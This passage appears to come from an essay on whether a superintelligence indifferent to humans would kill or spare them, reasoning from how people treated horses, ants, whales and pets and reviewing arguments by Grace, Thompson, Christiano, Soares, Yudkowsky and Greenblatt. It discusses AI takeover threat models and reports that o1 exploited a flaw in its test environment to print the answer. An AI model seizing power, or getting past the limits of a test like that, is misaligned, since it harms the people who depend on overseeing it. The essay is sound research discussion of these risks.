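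They argue that a few horses survived because they were still useful, and some others because people loved them. If someone had invented artificial horses that were cheaper to keep, more fun to ride and more affectionate, even fewer real ones would have survived. Humans would likewise survive a superintelligence only if they were useful to it or it cared about them. They rule out usefulness in the long run, because a superintelligence would have better uses for the matter and energy that people take up. They also think a superintelligence is unlikely to care about humans if companies race to build it.

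The later history of American horses fits their account and makes it slightly less bleak. Numbers recovered after about 1960, and the horse industry counted 9.2 million in 2003, most of them kept for recreation or company. That was more than in 1950, when many horses still worked. (The Department of Agriculture's figures are much lower because they leave out most horses that don't live on working farms.) Americans had become much richer and could more easily afford horses. A superintelligence would presumably be richer still, so even slight concern for humans might be enough for it to support many of them. How often humans show such concern for animals they have no use for is a separate question.

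A fall in human numbers would also have a different cause from the fall in horse numbers. Owners decide whether horses breed, so when farmers no longer needed horses, they soon bred fewer. Nobody makes that decision for humans, so people who lost their jobs to machines could go on having children. The danger to them would come from losing the income or land they depend on.

### Why people don't trade with ants

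When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, a common answer is "we don't trade with ants". The idea is that ants are so much less capable than humans that they have nothing to offer, and if they did, humans could just take it.

Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thinks this is wrong about ants. Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to a crack behind a wall, drive other insects off crops or check a building's foundations for rot. Humans can't take most of these services by force, and killing the ants would get them only some dirt and a few stolen crumbs.

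She works out what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 mg of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kg, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5, since the ants might need more than subsistence to give up foraging. To estimate how much they could clean, she uses a colony of meat ants that takes weeks to strip a carcass. If the carcass weighs 1.5 kg and the job takes three weeks, the ants move about 70 g a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll (about 50 g), so the colony could clear them every day for $5. A human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour.

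These numbers are somewhat inconsistent. A million ants that eat 2 kg a day must collect far more than 70 g, so either a smaller colony could do the job or a large one could clean many cafeterias. Either way, the ants would be even cheaper than Grace estimates. A health inspector might object to ants in a cafeteria, but Grace expects their advantage over people to be bigger inside pipes and on the outsides of skyscrapers.

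Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want or that they would give them something in return, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. Even a simple deal would help both sides. If people could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving, they wouldn't need to put down poison.

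AI systems can already communicate with people, so the main obstacle to trade with ants wouldn't prevent trade between humans and AI. A superintelligence might have thoughts that no human could follow, but Grace doesn't think this matters much, because "go over there and we won't kill you" is a useful message that doesn't require advanced concepts.

### Honeyguides and bees

People do make deals with at least one wild animal, and communication makes this possible. Greater honeyguides are African birds that eat beeswax and know where bees' nests are, but have trouble getting into them. In northern Mozambique, Yao honey hunters make a special call, a trill followed by a grunt, and a honeyguide leads them to a nest. The hunters smoke out the bees, take the honey and leave wax for the bird. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found that the call about doubled the chance that a bird would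 guide the hunters, compared with other sounds.

This supports Grace's explanation, since a honeyguide is far weaker and less intelligent than a human, yet people still reward it for its help. But in parts of Africa where people can buy sugar or keep their own hives, they have largely stopped following the birds, even though the birds can still find honey.

Honeybees are more secure, and people don't need to negotiate with them. Bees pollinate crops while gathering food for their colonies. Beekeepers provide hives, feed the colonies when food is short and treat them for parasites. Every February they truck more than a million hives to California's almond orchards, where growers pay them for the pollination. If a superintelligence needed something that humans produced just by living as they like, it would have a selfish reason to protect them, and people could live quite well as a result.

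Even so, bees get this treatment only where someone profits from it. Many beekeepers kill a queen after a year or two because a younger one lays more eggs. Wild bees also pollinate crops, but no beekeeper earns money from them, and they have fared worse. The rusty patched bumblebee, once common in the eastern and midwestern United States, has been federally listed as endangered since 2017. The arrangement also depends on bees being the cheapest way to pollinate almond trees, and engineers are already working on robots that might do it.

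### When there is nothing left to sell

Grace points out a weakness in her own argument. Ants can do things that humans can't, because humans don't know how to build robots as small and cheap as ants. Humans may eventually have no such advantage over AI systems. If a superintelligence needed something with hands to fix a pump, it could design a machine for the job. Grace accepts that at some point people will be less useful to AI systems than ants would be to people if ants could talk.

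She replies that an AI could become very powerful before it could do everything that people do, so humans might have niche uses for a while, as horses did on small cotton farms in the 1950s. She also argues that even someone with no skills can be worth paying to get out of the way.

The second reply helps less than it seems to. Offering honey makes sense only if it takes less money and effort than removing the ants another way. If poison costs a cent and honey costs a dollar, someone who doesn't care about ants will use poison, however well the ants understand the offer. Communication makes a deal possible, but the stronger party still compares the deal with its other options.

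### What comparative advantage proves

Economists have argued since David Ricardo in 1817 that someone who is worse at producing everything can still trade. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which means being able to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would.

Suppose an AI's robot can assemble 100 circuit boards a day or clean 100 solar panels, and each board is worth $1. A person can assemble only 1 board a day or clean 20 panels. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up a board for every panel it cleans. If the AI needs 20 panels cleaned, using the robot costs the AI $20 in lost boards. If the AI pays the person $10 to clean them instead, it saves $10, and the person earns ten times as much as they would by making boards.

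The argument is valid, and it explains why a surgeon who types very fast still hires a typist. But the person's pay depends on the robot's time being scarce. If the AI can add another robot for $5 a day, it can have the 20 panels cleaned for $1, because they take a fifth of the robot's day, so it would pay the person at most $1. The person still has a comparative advantage, but can no longer earn enough to eat. Horses ended up in much the same position. They always had a comparative advantage in something, but eventually their work was worth less than the oats they ate.

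The theorem also compares trade only with no trade. Suppose a person works a plot of land and produces 2 units a day for the AI, after subtracting what the AI pays. The AI could produce 10 units a day if it used the land itself.

- If they leave each other alone, the AI gets 0.
- If they trade, it gets 2.
- If it takes the land, it gets 10, minus the cost of taking it.

The AI and the person both do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, as Ricardo would predict, but the AI does better still by taking the land, unless taking it uses too many resources. If overcoming the person's resistance uses 800 units, the AI recovers them in 100 days, since it gains 8 extra units a day.

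With the same numbers, the person benefits if the AI respects ownership. They could rent the land to the AI for 6 units a day and have an income without working. The AI would keep 4 units, more than it gets by trading for the person's work. The better the AI is at using land, the more rent it can pay. Someone who owns no land would be worse off, though. Landlords who can get 6 units a day from an AI would want as much from a farmer who grows food for people, so people could go hungry even if nobody's property is taken.

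Whether the strong respect others' property has often depended on what they would lose by taking it. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue that white settlers bought land from Native Americans more often when they would have had to fight for it themselves. Once the United States had a standing army, other taxpayers bore much of the cost of taking land, and war became more common. This happened even though both sides were human, could talk to each other, and had traded for generations.

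### Thompson's model of a restrained superintelligence

Economists have long tried to explain why rulers who could take everything often don't. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies their explanations to AI. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. He then removes the humans' protections in his scenario one at a time.

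At first, governments can punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would prefer to steal zinc, but it would rather buy zinc than be punished for stealing it. So it buys zinc as long as the threat of punishment is credible, which requires that humans be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. If the AI takes everything, people leave permanently, so it may prefer to take a moderate amount every year.

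Thompson then considers an AI that has no rivals, and so has a monopoly on theft. People can't leave, but they have little reason to produce more if the AI takes everything. The AI therefore has an interest in keeping them productive, and may tax them instead of robbing them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a settled dictator may do less damage than roving bandits.

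The same condition decides both of these cases. The AI holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is what it gets each year if it takes a moderate amount. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. As a made-up example, if S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, the AI takes the moderate amount if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

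In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it doesn't care whether they are productive later. People therefore produce only enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, which it does if β ≥ I/E, where E is what it gains from trade, I is what it gains by ignoring humans and using its time elsewhere, and β is the discount for having to wait. Thompson adapted this from Peter Leeson's work on precolonial west central Africa, where traders dealt with bandits in this way.

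He concludes that an AI would plunder humans completely only if they couldn't punish it, they couldn't leave, and it was impatient. This is a useful correction to the assumption that a powerful AI that is indifferent to humans must lead to disaster.

The model has a large gap, however, because it doesn't let the AI remove humans and mine the zinc with its own machines. The AI can only trade with them, tax them, rob them or ignore them. Thompson justifies this with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining, but its time would be better spent on harder problems, such as engineering for interstellar travel. As with the solar panels, this argument holds only while the AI's time is scarce. If the AI can easily build more mining robots, it can mine the zinc and work on the harder problems too.

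Adding that option reverses the effect of patience. In the land example, suppose that the AI can take 2 units a day in tax forever, or pay 800 units once to clear the land and then get 10 units a day. Clearing it is better if

(10 − 2) / (1 − δ) > 800

which is true when δ, now measured from one day to the next, is above 0.99. An impatient AI would settle for the tax, while a patient one would pay the cost now for the sake of the larger income later. So patience protects people only if they are the best available use of the land they occupy.

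Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them through pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But people would have to pay with something the AI wants, and an AI that needs nothing from them may not want anything they have.

Thompson also considers enslavement. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and he says this would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. Perhaps it would, but people could still suffer when the harm is a by-product of raising output, as broiler chickens do when breeding for fast growth makes them lame.

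Humans have more to bargain with now than they would against a superintelligence, because AI systems still need people to build their data centres and keep the power on. In principle, people could trade that help for a promise of good treatment later. Grace doubts that an ant could keep a promise, but in this trade the doubt is about whether the superintelligence would keep its promise. Once it no longer needed people, it would have little reason to do so unless it cared about keeping its word or other AIs would punish it for cheating.

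## Whales, wildlife and pets: how far human restraint reaches

If a superintelligence no longer needed humans, their future would depend largely on whether it cared about them. Humans care about some animals they don't need. People have stopped hunting most whales, they pay to protect wildlife, and they share their homes with dogs and cats.

### How whalers nearly exterminated the blue whale

For centuries blue whales were too fast for whalers in rowing boats, and their carcasses sank. From 1868, whalers in northern Norway solved both problems with motorised boats, explosive harpoons and better towing gear, according to *What Do We Know About Hybrid Blue and Fin Whales?*. By 1904 whalers had reached the Antarctic, where most of the world's blue whales fed. In the 1920s they began using factory ships with stern ramps, which let crews haul whole whales aboard and cut them up at sea.

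About 239,000 Antarctic blue whales lived before the hunt, with a likely range of 202,000 to 311,000. Whalers killed roughly 346,000, more than the original population, because the survivors kept breeding. By 1973 only about 360 were left, and possibly as few as 150. Commercial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales of all species in the 20th century, according to Humane Society International.

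Manufacturers turned whale oil into margarine and soap. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), set up under a 1946 treaty, limited the Antarctic catch but counted it in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. The limit applied to all these species together, so a crew that made its living from the more common fin whales could still kill any blue whale it met. In the same way, hunters who lived on deer could have killed the last mammoths.

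Even a single owner of all the whales might have killed them off. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973) that wiping out a slow-breeding species can be the most profitable policy. Suppose a whale population grows by 4% a year and money in the bank earns 7%. The owner makes more by killing all the whales now and banking the proceeds, as long as even the last ones sell for more than they cost to catch.

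Antarctic blue whales received legal protection in the mid-1960s (*Historical baleen plates indicate that once abundant Antarctic blue and fin whales*), but Soviet fleets kept killing them illegally. The population has grown since, but nobody knows exactly how large it is. Researchers estimated from ship surveys that there were 2,280 whales in 1998 and that their number was growing by about 8% a year. At that rate, there would have been more than 10,000 by 2018. But Olson, Kinzey and colleagues estimated only 1,817 (range 714 to 4,624) for the 2018/19 season in *Capture-recapture estimates of Antarctic blue whale abundance and population growth rate* (2025). They warn that their figure may be too low because they sampled some areas more than others. If there are about 2,000 whales now and the population grows by 8% a year, it will take about 60 years to return to its original size.

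Blue whales in the eastern North Pacific have done better. The IWC puts their population at around 2,000 and considers it close to recovery.

### The 1982 moratorium

A ban on commercial whaling needed three-quarters of the votes cast at the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In 1980 a proposal to protect only the sperm whale failed with 14 votes in favour and six against, or 70% (NZPA-Reuter, *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*). The commission had 24 members then. Two years later 37 countries took part in the vote, and most of the newcomers had no whaling industry. On 23 July 1982, in Brighton, the commission approved a halt to all commercial whaling by 25 votes to seven, or 78%, with five abstentions. Reuters (1982) filmed crowds outside chanting "Save the Whale" and reported cheers from many of the delegates.

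The ban was meant to be provisional, but it is still in force. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season and provided for a full assessment of the effects by 1990, after which the commission could set new limits.

Eight countries still had whaling industries in 1982, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru, Brazil and Spain. All of them except Spain voted against the ban, and no other country did. So 24 of the 25 countries that voted for the ban had no whaling industry to lose.

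### Whether concern or cheap substitutes did more

The timing suggests that economics did more than concern for whales to end the killing. The world's catch peaked in the early 1960s and had been falling for about 20 years when the IWC voted for the ban. Whales had become so scarce that each one cost much more to catch. People also bought fewer whale products as they grew richer, and vegetable oils and petroleum products could replace whale oil in most uses. Some national fleets had stopped whaling before the ban, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). EBSCO reports that the industry was struggling to make a profit by the early 1980s.

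However, a cheap substitute had appeared once before without saving the whales. *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) describes how American whaling declined in the last three decades of the 19th century, when the market for oil was weak. Kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps. But Norwegian whalers had better boats and harpoons, chemists found ways to turn the oil into solid fat for margarine, and whalers killed far more whales in the 20th century. Even when a substitute removes one reason to kill an animal, people may find another.

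Public concern for whales came late. The historian Nathaniel Philbrick told Freakonomics Radio that nobody seemed to treat whales as majestic creatures while people's economic welfare depended on them. The "save the whales" movement took off in the 1970s, when few people in rich countries still earned a living from whaling.

Concern for whales has probably mattered more since the ban than it did before. There are now enough whales of some species to hunt again. The IWC's most recent estimate for Antarctic minke whales, from 1998, is more than 500,000, and a model it reports puts Southern Hemisphere humpbacks above 96,000 in 2015. Yet only Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted whales commercially since the late 1980s. The IWC can't enforce its rules, but the United States has put economic pressure on whaling countries, and in 2014 Australia won a case against Japan's Antarctic programme at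 the International Court of Justice.

Scarcity and substitutes seem to have ended most whaling, and concern for whales has helped keep it from returning. This is real restraint, but most people give up little, since they would not eat whale anyway. It also relied on some humans being strong enough to pressure others. Whales could not have defended themselves, and humans facing a superintelligence might likewise depend on other powerful AIs that were on their side.

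Whales still die where saving them would interfere with other human activities. According to the IWC, fewer than 400 North Atlantic right whales remained in the western North Atlantic in 2019. The main threats to them are fishing gear and collisions with ships. The crews don't want to kill whales, but slowing ships and using safer gear costs money.

### What the world spends on conservation

Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated in *Financing Nature* (2020) that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15% of that year's world output of about $88 trillion. The UN Environment Programme, using a broader definition that includes work such as restoring farmland, put the total at about $200 billion for 2022, or 0.2% of output. Neither figure measures kindness to animals, because a government may protect a forest to keep a city's water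 clean for people, even if the animals living there also benefit.

Deutz and colleagues also estimated that governments spent $274 billion to $542 billion a year on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage biodiversity. That is roughly two to four times total global spending on protecting biodiversity.

Conservation mostly aims to protect species, and managers often kill individual animals to do it. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that would let trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years, because barred owls are pushing the rarer northern spotted owl out of its forests. South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994 to keep the population at a level managers thought the park could support.

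Vets and guards look after individual mountain gorillas, but a species has to be very rare or very popular to get that sort of care. An AI that valued humanity the way conservationists value most species might be satisfied with a healthy breeding population. Ten thousand people chosen for genetic variety, about one in every 800,000 alive today, could be enough.

### Pets

Pets get individual attention that most wild animals don't. The American Pet Products Association estimates that Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024. That is roughly 0.5% of the country's output and, by Deutz's count, more than the whole world spent on conserving biodiversity. Many owners will pay thousands of dollars for an operation on a dog that will never do any work. If a superintelligence felt this way about each human, people would have a good chance of being safe and comfortable.

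But owners decide nearly everything about a pet's life, including whether it may have young. Most American owners neuter their dogs and cats, and for good reason. Shelters still killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024 and would have to kill more if pets bred freely. Yet few would accept sterilizing people because there were too few homes for them.

Breeders have also changed dogs to suit human tastes. Many people like the flat faces of bulldogs and French bulldogs, but those faces make it hard for many of the dogs to breathe. In a survey of British pedigree dogs, Katy Evans and Vicki Adams (2010) found that vets delivered more than 80% of litters in both breeds by caesarean section, largely because the puppies' heads are too big for their mothers. The people who buy these dogs generally love them, yet bulldogs suffer from being bred for their looks, much as broiler chickens suffer from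 being bred for meat. An owner's affection therefore doesn't guarantee that the owner will want what is good for the animal.

Most pets probably live well all the same, and a healthy mongrel in a kind home may have a better life than a wolf.

### Christiano's millionth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks this sort of evidence should make people less sure that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that humans care at least a little about the preferences of weak creatures that already exist. He means that people care slightly about real cows getting what they want, not just about the world containing some attractive cows. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes a nice agent, which gives what others want some weight for its own sake, from an agent that only wants to fill the universe with its favourite pattern and would destroy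 anyone who didn't fit it.

Christiano thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist. The figures support him if the standard is only a millionth. That share of world output is a little over $100 million a year, and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals alone spends more. He accepts that people kill cows, but says they do so when it meaningfully helps them achieve something else.

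In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that a superintelligence would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. If so, even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough for it to spare them. Humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, would give at least a millionth of their resources to kindness, so he finds it odd to be 90% confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth.

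He gives two further reasons. The first is that human preferences are a jumble, and if an AI's are too, there are many chances for one small part of them to be kind. The second is that a little kindness would take so few resources that it would barely put an AI at a disadvantage against its competitors. This second reason is weaker if many AIs are racing for resources, because a small disadvantage can decide a close race, and the AIs that spared nothing for humans might come to outnumber the rest.

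Christiano gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, partly because an AI might kill them to win a conflict or might fail to coordinate with other AIs. He also thinks handing over control of the future would be a serious mistake even if everyone survived.

His argument needs one refinement, because caring slightly about something doesn't always mean spending a slight share on it. Someone who likes coffee a little more than tea may buy coffee every time and never buy tea. Let k be the value that an AI puts on human survival, as a fraction of the value it puts on everything it could do with all its resources. Let c be the fraction of that value it would lose by sparing humans. It spares them if

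k > c

If k is a trillionth and c is a billionth, humans get nothing, rather than a trillionth of the AI's resources. But if the AI cares less and less about each extra galaxy, c may be much smaller than the share of resources it gives up, which makes humans safer.

Other wishes may also outweigh a little kindness. People spend far more on eating animals than on helping them, so even if they gave a thousandth of their income to animal welfare, that wouldn't mean a chicken was treated well. Christiano's argument is about an AI that is otherwise indifferent to humans. An AI that wanted to use humans for something could be slightly kind to them and still do them great harm.

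### Soares on pseudokindness

Soares agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He calls this trait pseudokindness because "kindness" suggests more than he thinks the definition guarantees. His main objection is that there are many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences, and most wouldn't give humans a good life.

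An AI might grant people's wishes, for example, but only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. It might try to give a baby what the baby wants, but a baby has no settled view on whether it would like to grow up. People's wishes also conflict, and often differ from what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out what humans would want on reflection, but he doubts that it would happen to care about that version of their preferences over all the others.

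He also denies that humans are pseudokind. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship, which they never asked for. He suspects that people would treat a young alien civilisation in much the same way, by improving it according to human ideas. A trillionth of an AI's resources is a tiny amount, but the AI still has no reason to use it on what humans want if it can use it on something similar that it likes better.

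Christiano replies that ordinary people don't help others in this way. If the creatures hated the help, people would stop and try something else, and respecting others' preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives. He thinks an AI could easily avoid an outcome that humans considered as bad as death without solving any deep problem about what humans would want after ideal reflection.

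The animal cases partly support both Christiano and Soares. A conservationist who fences off a reserve and leaves the animals alone acts roughly as Christiano describes. Bulldog breeders fit Soares's account better, since they have changed an animal they love into one they prefer. But neither wild animals nor bulldogs can object in words, and people are usually much more willing to override a creature that can't. Christiano's reply is strongest when the weaker party can talk, provided the stronger one is the kind of agent that accepts a refusal.

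Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He said he would now give this at least one chance in a thousand. Such an outcome would be closer to how humans have treated bulldogs than to how they have treated whales.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes some people's expectation that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because space is so large. He supposes that superintelligences surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless they left a gap. By leaving one, they would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the fraction that falls on Earth.

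The fraction follows from geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r, about 6,400 km, on a sphere whose radius d is the distance between them, about 150 million km. The share of light it catches is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, and he won't send $77 to a stranger who asks for it. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but that being rich doesn't make him want any particular thing.

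Now suppose that an AI follows Christiano's lower figure and gives humans a trillionth of its resources, or 10⁻¹². If it controls only the Sun, this doesn't pay for Earth's sunlight, which costs about 450 times as much. If it controls 450 stars like the Sun, it does. Our galaxy has at least 10¹¹ stars. If they were all as bright as the Sun, a trillionth of their combined output would be

10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.1 of the Sun's output

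which is about 220 million times what Earth receives. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the real multiple would be several times lower, but it would still be enormous.

People could survive on much less than Earth's full sunlight. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A trillionth of that is 380 trillion watts, nearly 20 times as much power as humanity uses, or about 46,000 watts per person. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so there would be enough to grow everyone's food under lamps even if the process wasted 99% of the energy. But Earth's oceans and forests would be gone and people would be living in shelters, so a superintelligence that spared humans using as little energy as possible might keep them in something more like a zoo than a nature reserve.

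The calculation leaves out a good deal. First, it assumes that the AI cares a trillionth. If the AI doesn't care at all, the result is zero however many stars there are. Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree on every figure above and still disagree about whether the AI would care at all.

It also leaves out the time needed to reach other stars. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and the far side of the galaxy is tens of thousands of light years away. The AI would have to decide what to do with Earth while it controlled only the Sun and expected to control the other stars later. Whether it counted those stars among its resources might depend on how patient it was.

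According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, the main drawback for an AI of sparing Earth would be delay, rather than lost sunlight, because it couldn't build its industry as quickly if it had to avoid boiling the oceans or digging up the planet. He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which he equates to losing well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord similarly estimates that about one part in five billion of what could be reached becomes unreachable each year as the universe expands, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

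Finally, an AI might have reasons to kill people that are unrelated to energy. It might do so to win or keep power, since humans who have built one superintelligence could build another that competes with it. Greenblatt thinks a tiny amount of concern would do little to prevent these deaths. He also points out that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that need few resources but are unlike the rest of what they do, so an AI might care slightly about humans and never act on it.

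Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. Allowing for cases where that motivation wouldn't be enough, and for deaths from other causes, he estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. The final percentages mostly reflect what each person finds plausible, since two people can accept the same argument and still start from such different numbers.

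Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies will keep building more persistent AIs because these solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which the company tested on breaking into computers in 2024. The software that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start, so the model found another fault in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the software and print out the answer. This is good evidence of persistence on a set task, but much weaker evidence that a system would keep wanting more energy without limit, although only one such system among many would be enough to use up the light.

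### Whether the wish to preserve nature is a human peculiarity

Yudkowsky and Soares call the human wish to preserve nature a "weird contingent drive" in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website. They expect an AI to end up with strange drives of its own, probably not including this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that human concern for other species would be a poor model even if an AI had it. People campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public notice. Many people would happily get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a humanity with perfect technology would preserve these flies exactly as they are. It might alter them to cause less pain. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might find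 some human states of mind just as repellent, and produce a new breed of people without loneliness, or without music.

The second argument fits the evidence well, since people do preserve selectively and their other values decide what they keep. The first argument is harder to assess. Yudkowsky has listed many accidents of human history that could have made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place. Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the list. He argues that if ten separate accidents each added a little kindness, kindness can't be very hard to produce, and other minds would probably have similar accidents. He grants that evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to see when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers may go on training an AI after it is that clever.

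The history of whaling suggests that the drive also depends on circumstances. The people who cheered in Brighton had much the same brains as the whalers of 1904. The main differences were that they were richer, knew more about whales and had less need for the oil. Concern for whales spread within a few decades, so a mind capable of such concern can go a long time without showing it. Only a few hundred Antarctic blue whales were left by the time they were protected.

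## Whether it would be wrong: moral status and beings above us

Predicting how a superintelligence would treat humans doesn't require deciding whether whalers or chicken farmers did anything wrong. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, the political philosopher Brian Barry likewise separates what the strong do from what is just. He starts from David Hume's theory that rules of justice arise only under certain conditions, one of which is that the parties are roughly equal in power. Barry suggests treating this as a theory of when moral rules actually restrain people, rather than of what is just. He thinks it then explains how victors in war treated the people they had defeated, how European settlers treated native peoples in North America and Australia, and how humans treat other animals. The explanation doesn't excuse any of it. Barry also remarks that humans seem endlessly able to invent justifications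 for cruelty, which is a reason to scrutinize any theory that permits the strong to do what they would have done without it.

If a superintelligence acted on moral beliefs, we would need to know what those beliefs were to predict how it would treat humans, whether or not they were true.

### The argument from intelligence

The philosopher McGinn (1993) gave an early version of the moral reading in *Apes, Humans, Aliens, Vampires and Robots*. He argues that humans treat their power over other species as part of the natural order when it is luck. He thinks people half know this, because they make films in which aliens enslave humans, vampires keep them as a herd, or a computer network builds robots to kill them. Audiences side with the humans and don't think the other side's greater power justifies what it does. McGinn asks what rules we would want a stronger species to follow in its treatment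 of us, and says we should follow those rules in our treatment of apes.

Luck isn't enough to support this conclusion. We are also lucky not to be wheat, and nobody thinks this gives wheat a right to be left unharvested. McGinn needs a further claim about what apes are like, and he makes one when he says that they should have the rights their intrinsic nature demands. But people who defend the use of animals also appeal to what animals are like, and often to their lower intelligence. That defence leads to the following argument:

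1. Humans may use animals for their own purposes because humans are much more intelligent.
2. If much greater intelligence entitles humans to use animals, it entitles any being to use others that are much less intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would stand to humans in intelligence as humans stand to the animals they use.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence may use humans for its own purposes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to give up at least one of them, but the argument doesn't settle which. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), points out that all arguments from consistency have this limit. His example is a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat but can't do it where he is without smashing a cow's head. Someone who finds no difference between this and killing a cow for the pleasure of eating it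 might give up beef, but might instead decide that the man may swing the bat. Similarly, someone could keep eating pork and accept that a superintelligence would be entitled to use humans.

### Singer and humans with severe cognitive disabilities

The philosopher Peter Singer rejects premise 1. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argues that pain matters because of how bad it is for whoever feels it, and that being more intelligent doesn't make someone's pain matter more. Most people already accept this about humans, since they don't think a professor's toothache matters more than anyone else's.

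Singer popularised the word "speciesism", which the psychologist Richard Ryder had coined a few years earlier. It means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. *Science and Speciesism* explains that critics of speciesism rely on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whatever the species. Science can partly settle how comparable the interests of humans and other animals are. Singer thinks killing a typical adult human is worse than killing a pig. He and Helga Kuhse attribute the difference to capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, in a passage quoted in Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*.

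Singer's best-known argument against premise 1 concerns humans with severe cognitive disabilities. Some people can't reason or plan any better than a pig, and nearly everyone agrees it would be monstrous to farm them or use them in painful experiments. If intelligence were what protected humans from such treatment, these people would have no more protection than pigs. Singer concludes that something else must protect them, and that if it is their capacity to suffer, pigs have that capacity too.

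Bonnie Steinbock replies in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* that there is an important difference between speciesism and racism or sexism. Cows can be kept out of school because they can't benefit from education, but that reason can't justify excluding women, who can benefit. This is a good answer to the comparison with sexism, but it doesn't answer the argument about disability, because some humans can't benefit from school either.

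Many philosophers therefore look beyond a person's present abilities. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, notes that most of them think infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities deserve no less moral regard than other people. Those who base this regard on rational thought must then count abilities that someone will have, once had or could have had, or the abilities typical of their group. This protects disabled humans without protecting pigs, but the conclusion about superintelligence still applies to all humans, because even typical humans would be far less intelligent than a superintelligence.

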